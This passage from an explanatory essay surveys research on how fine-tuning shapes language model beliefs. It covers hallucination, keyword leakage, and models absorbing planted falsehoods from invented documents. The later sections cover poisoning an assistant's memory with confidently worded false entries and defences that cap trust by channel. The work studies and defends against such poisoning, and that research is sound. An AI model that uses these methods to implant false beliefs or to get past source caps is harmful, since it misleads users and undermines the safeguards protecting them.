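Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Engineers can therefore train a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions by attaching that response to the unfamiliar examples. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damages what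 it knew about others, and that mixing old facts back in only partly helps.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They tested the model on facts that it already knew well and that were not in the training set. Accuracy rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed steady when the training set held only known facts.

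They then invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had names made from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. In a version with 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance to real names, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the resemblance increased.

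Adding more new facts did much more damage when their names resembled stored names. The codes did almost no damage, although a novelty score based on distance from stored items would rank them as the newest material.

The remedy that worked best was a KL-divergence penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In Bayesian surprise, a large KL divergence is a sign that a learner has gained something. Here the engineers penalized the same quantity because they wanted to change the model's beliefs about Bergadena without changing its beliefs about Milan.

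### Vermilion water

A single new fact can also spread into answers where it doesn't belong. For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained models on them one at a time. The texts ranged from plain truths through falsehoods to shuffled words. After a model learned a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, it was more likely to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

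The researchers measured leakage as the average factor by which the keyword's probability rose across unrelated prompts on the same theme. They compared eight properties of each text measurable before training, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of leakage was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. Leakage was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand (10 bits of surprisal), and there was very little when it was higher. Three presentations of a text, spread out among other training data, were enough to produce this pattern.

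Surprisal is useful here as a warning, because an engineer can calculate it before training and rewrite the risky texts instead of dropping them. Sun and colleagues added intermediate sentences that led up to the surprising word, which spread the surprise over several words. This reduced leakage by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models, and the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters reduced leakage by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. The surprising word's probability predicted leakage much less well when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

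Nobody knows why this happens. One idea was that learning an improbable word takes a bigger change to the model, and that this change causes the leakage. Leakage grew in step with learning in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. It was mostly confined to the keyword's theme, which is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts disturb related ones.

### Plausible falsehoods

If training worked like the museum calculation, a model would weigh both how plausible a claim was and who made it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented documents that presented a false claim as true, then tested whether the models used it in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. They found strong signs that the models weighed plausibility and almost none that they weighed the source.

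Models learned plausible falsehoods firmly. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the correct 350°F, generally defended the figure in an argument with another model. Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge were less firmly held. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The probability that a model assigned to a falsehood before training predicted much of the variation in how firmly the model held it afterwards, with r² near 0.6 on most tests.

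Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, and the models absorbed them about equally well. An earlier paper by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), had suggested that the source can matter. Even an explicit warning may not help. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat it as true. In the museum table, such a warning belongs in the bottom row, where a message lowers belief in what it asserts.

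Models can learn to trust a particular channel if they are trained specifically to trust it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept statements in one marked part of the prompt. It reports that the rate of belief in new false statements placed there rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after 100 training facts and to 0.86 after 10,000. Because these statements were false, the models were trusting the channel without checking its content.

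Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied a false claim that circulated during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police reported that 183 people faced legal action and that 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After the researchers trained models on these posts, 15 of 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183.

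They then varied the number and the wording separately. Texts with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers, while texts with the inflated number and accurate wording never produced it. A filter that scored individual tokens by surprisal could easily flag the number but let the phrase through.

Correcting a model after it has learned false information may not fully repair it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capital cities and then on the true ones, after which it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also tested it with a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. It succeeded 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while a model that received the same correction but had never been trained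 on the false capitals succeeded 88.4% of the time. This result comes from one model and three runs. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model succeeded 82.7% of the time.

### A memory that weighs its sources

An assistant's memory is easier to fix than a model's parameters, because its designer can store the reliability of each entry. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents a memory that holds a probability distribution for each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer. Each new statement has a reliability r. The update multiplies the probability of the stated value by r and the probability of each alternative by a share of 1 − r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two possible values, this is the same calculation as in the museum example.

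At first, the system did barely better than a rule that kept the newest statement, scoring 36.8 against 36.3 on a strict measure of word overlap across 385 questions about long conversations. People in those conversations rarely contradicted themselves, and the system treated every statement as equally reliable. In a simulation with contradictory statements, Bayesian updating with the same reliability for every statement (a constant r) was right 67% of the time, against 74% for keeping the newest. When updating used each statement's true reliability, it was right every time.

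Real statements don't come with reliability ratings, so Singh had a language model estimate reliability from wording such as "maybe" or "confirmed". He tested this on 60 invented scenarios. Where confident statements were usually true, the memory was right 100% of the time, compared with 67% for keeping the newest statement and 90% for a language model that read everything. Where he made the hesitant statements the true ones, the memory was never right. He built the link between confidence and truth into the other scenarios, so the 100% is evidence that the mechanism works when wording is a good guide to truth, but little evidence of how good a guide it is in ordinary conversation.

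Anyone planting a false entry can word it confidently, and the system gave confidently worded falsehoods an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped an entry's reliability, r, at the level of trust assigned to its channel, such as a scraped web page, so that wording could only lower r from that cap. The table shows how often planted entries overturned a belief established by four trusted observations when the channel's cap was 0.2.

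| Rule | 1 planted entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row follows from how each entry changes the odds. With two possible values, an entry of reliability r multiplies the odds of its claim by r ÷ (1 − r), which is 9 for a reliability of 0.9, 1.5 for 0.6, 1 for 0.5 and a quarter for 0.2. Starting from even odds, four observations at 0.9 give odds of 6,561 to 1, which 22 contrary entries at 0.6 would overturn. Entries at 0.5 or below cannot overturn them, however many there are, and Singh found that the protection failed above about 0.55. But by his formula, the safe limit falls as the number of possible values grows, and is one third for three values.

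The underlying weakness is that the formula counts 50 copies of a message as 50 independent reports, much as AutoDiscovery counted repeated answers from one model as separate evidence. Another way to limit a source's influence would be to count it only once per claim, but none of the four rules does that.

Singh also acknowledges that he assigned the trust levels by hand. If false content reached the memory through a tool that the assistant trusted, it inherited the tool's high rating and the protection disappeared. Labelling the content with its original source restored the protection in the simulation, but Singh didn't build a system that can trace sources on its own.

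### Rejecting true corrections

A cap that blocks false entries also blocks true ones. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% at the highest noise level. With two possible values, each correction at 0.3 multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.43, so repeating it raises the probability that the memory assigns to the wrong value. A cap of 0.5 would resist a flood of planted entries equally well, and would ignore the corrections rather than count them against the truth. A cap below 0.5 makes sense only for a source known to be wrong more often than right.

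Distrusting whatever is surprising has a similar drawback, and it can make a learner trust good sources less. Suppose the woman with the museum plan doesn't know the sender and thinks it equally likely that he is right 99% of the time or right half the time. She gives his message a probability of 10.8% if he is reliable and 50% if he is guessing. By Bayes' rule, her belief that he is reliable falls from 50% to 18%. The surer she is of a mistaken belief, the less she trusts someone who corrects it. If she had been 99.9% sure that the museum was open, her belief that he is reliable would have fallen to 2%.

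A filter that relied on plausibility would also have misjudged real events. Slocum and colleagues used some news that broke after their model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Before further training, the model tended to find the false versions, in which nothing had happened, more plausible because the true events were surprising.

The woman can check a message instead of simply believing or rejecting it. If she phones the museum and finds it closed, her belief that the sender is reliable rises to 66%, and if she finds it open, it falls to 2%. A second sender can partly replace checking. If two people who are each right 90% of the time independently tell her that the museum is closed, the probability that it is closed rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, whereas a forwarded copy of the first message should leave it at 50%.

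Checking takes time, so a filter could check only the messages that would change a decision. The system can store the rest unchecked if it records where they came from. Singh's memory system already saves the supporting text with every change of belief, so a later check could reverse a change based on a bad source.
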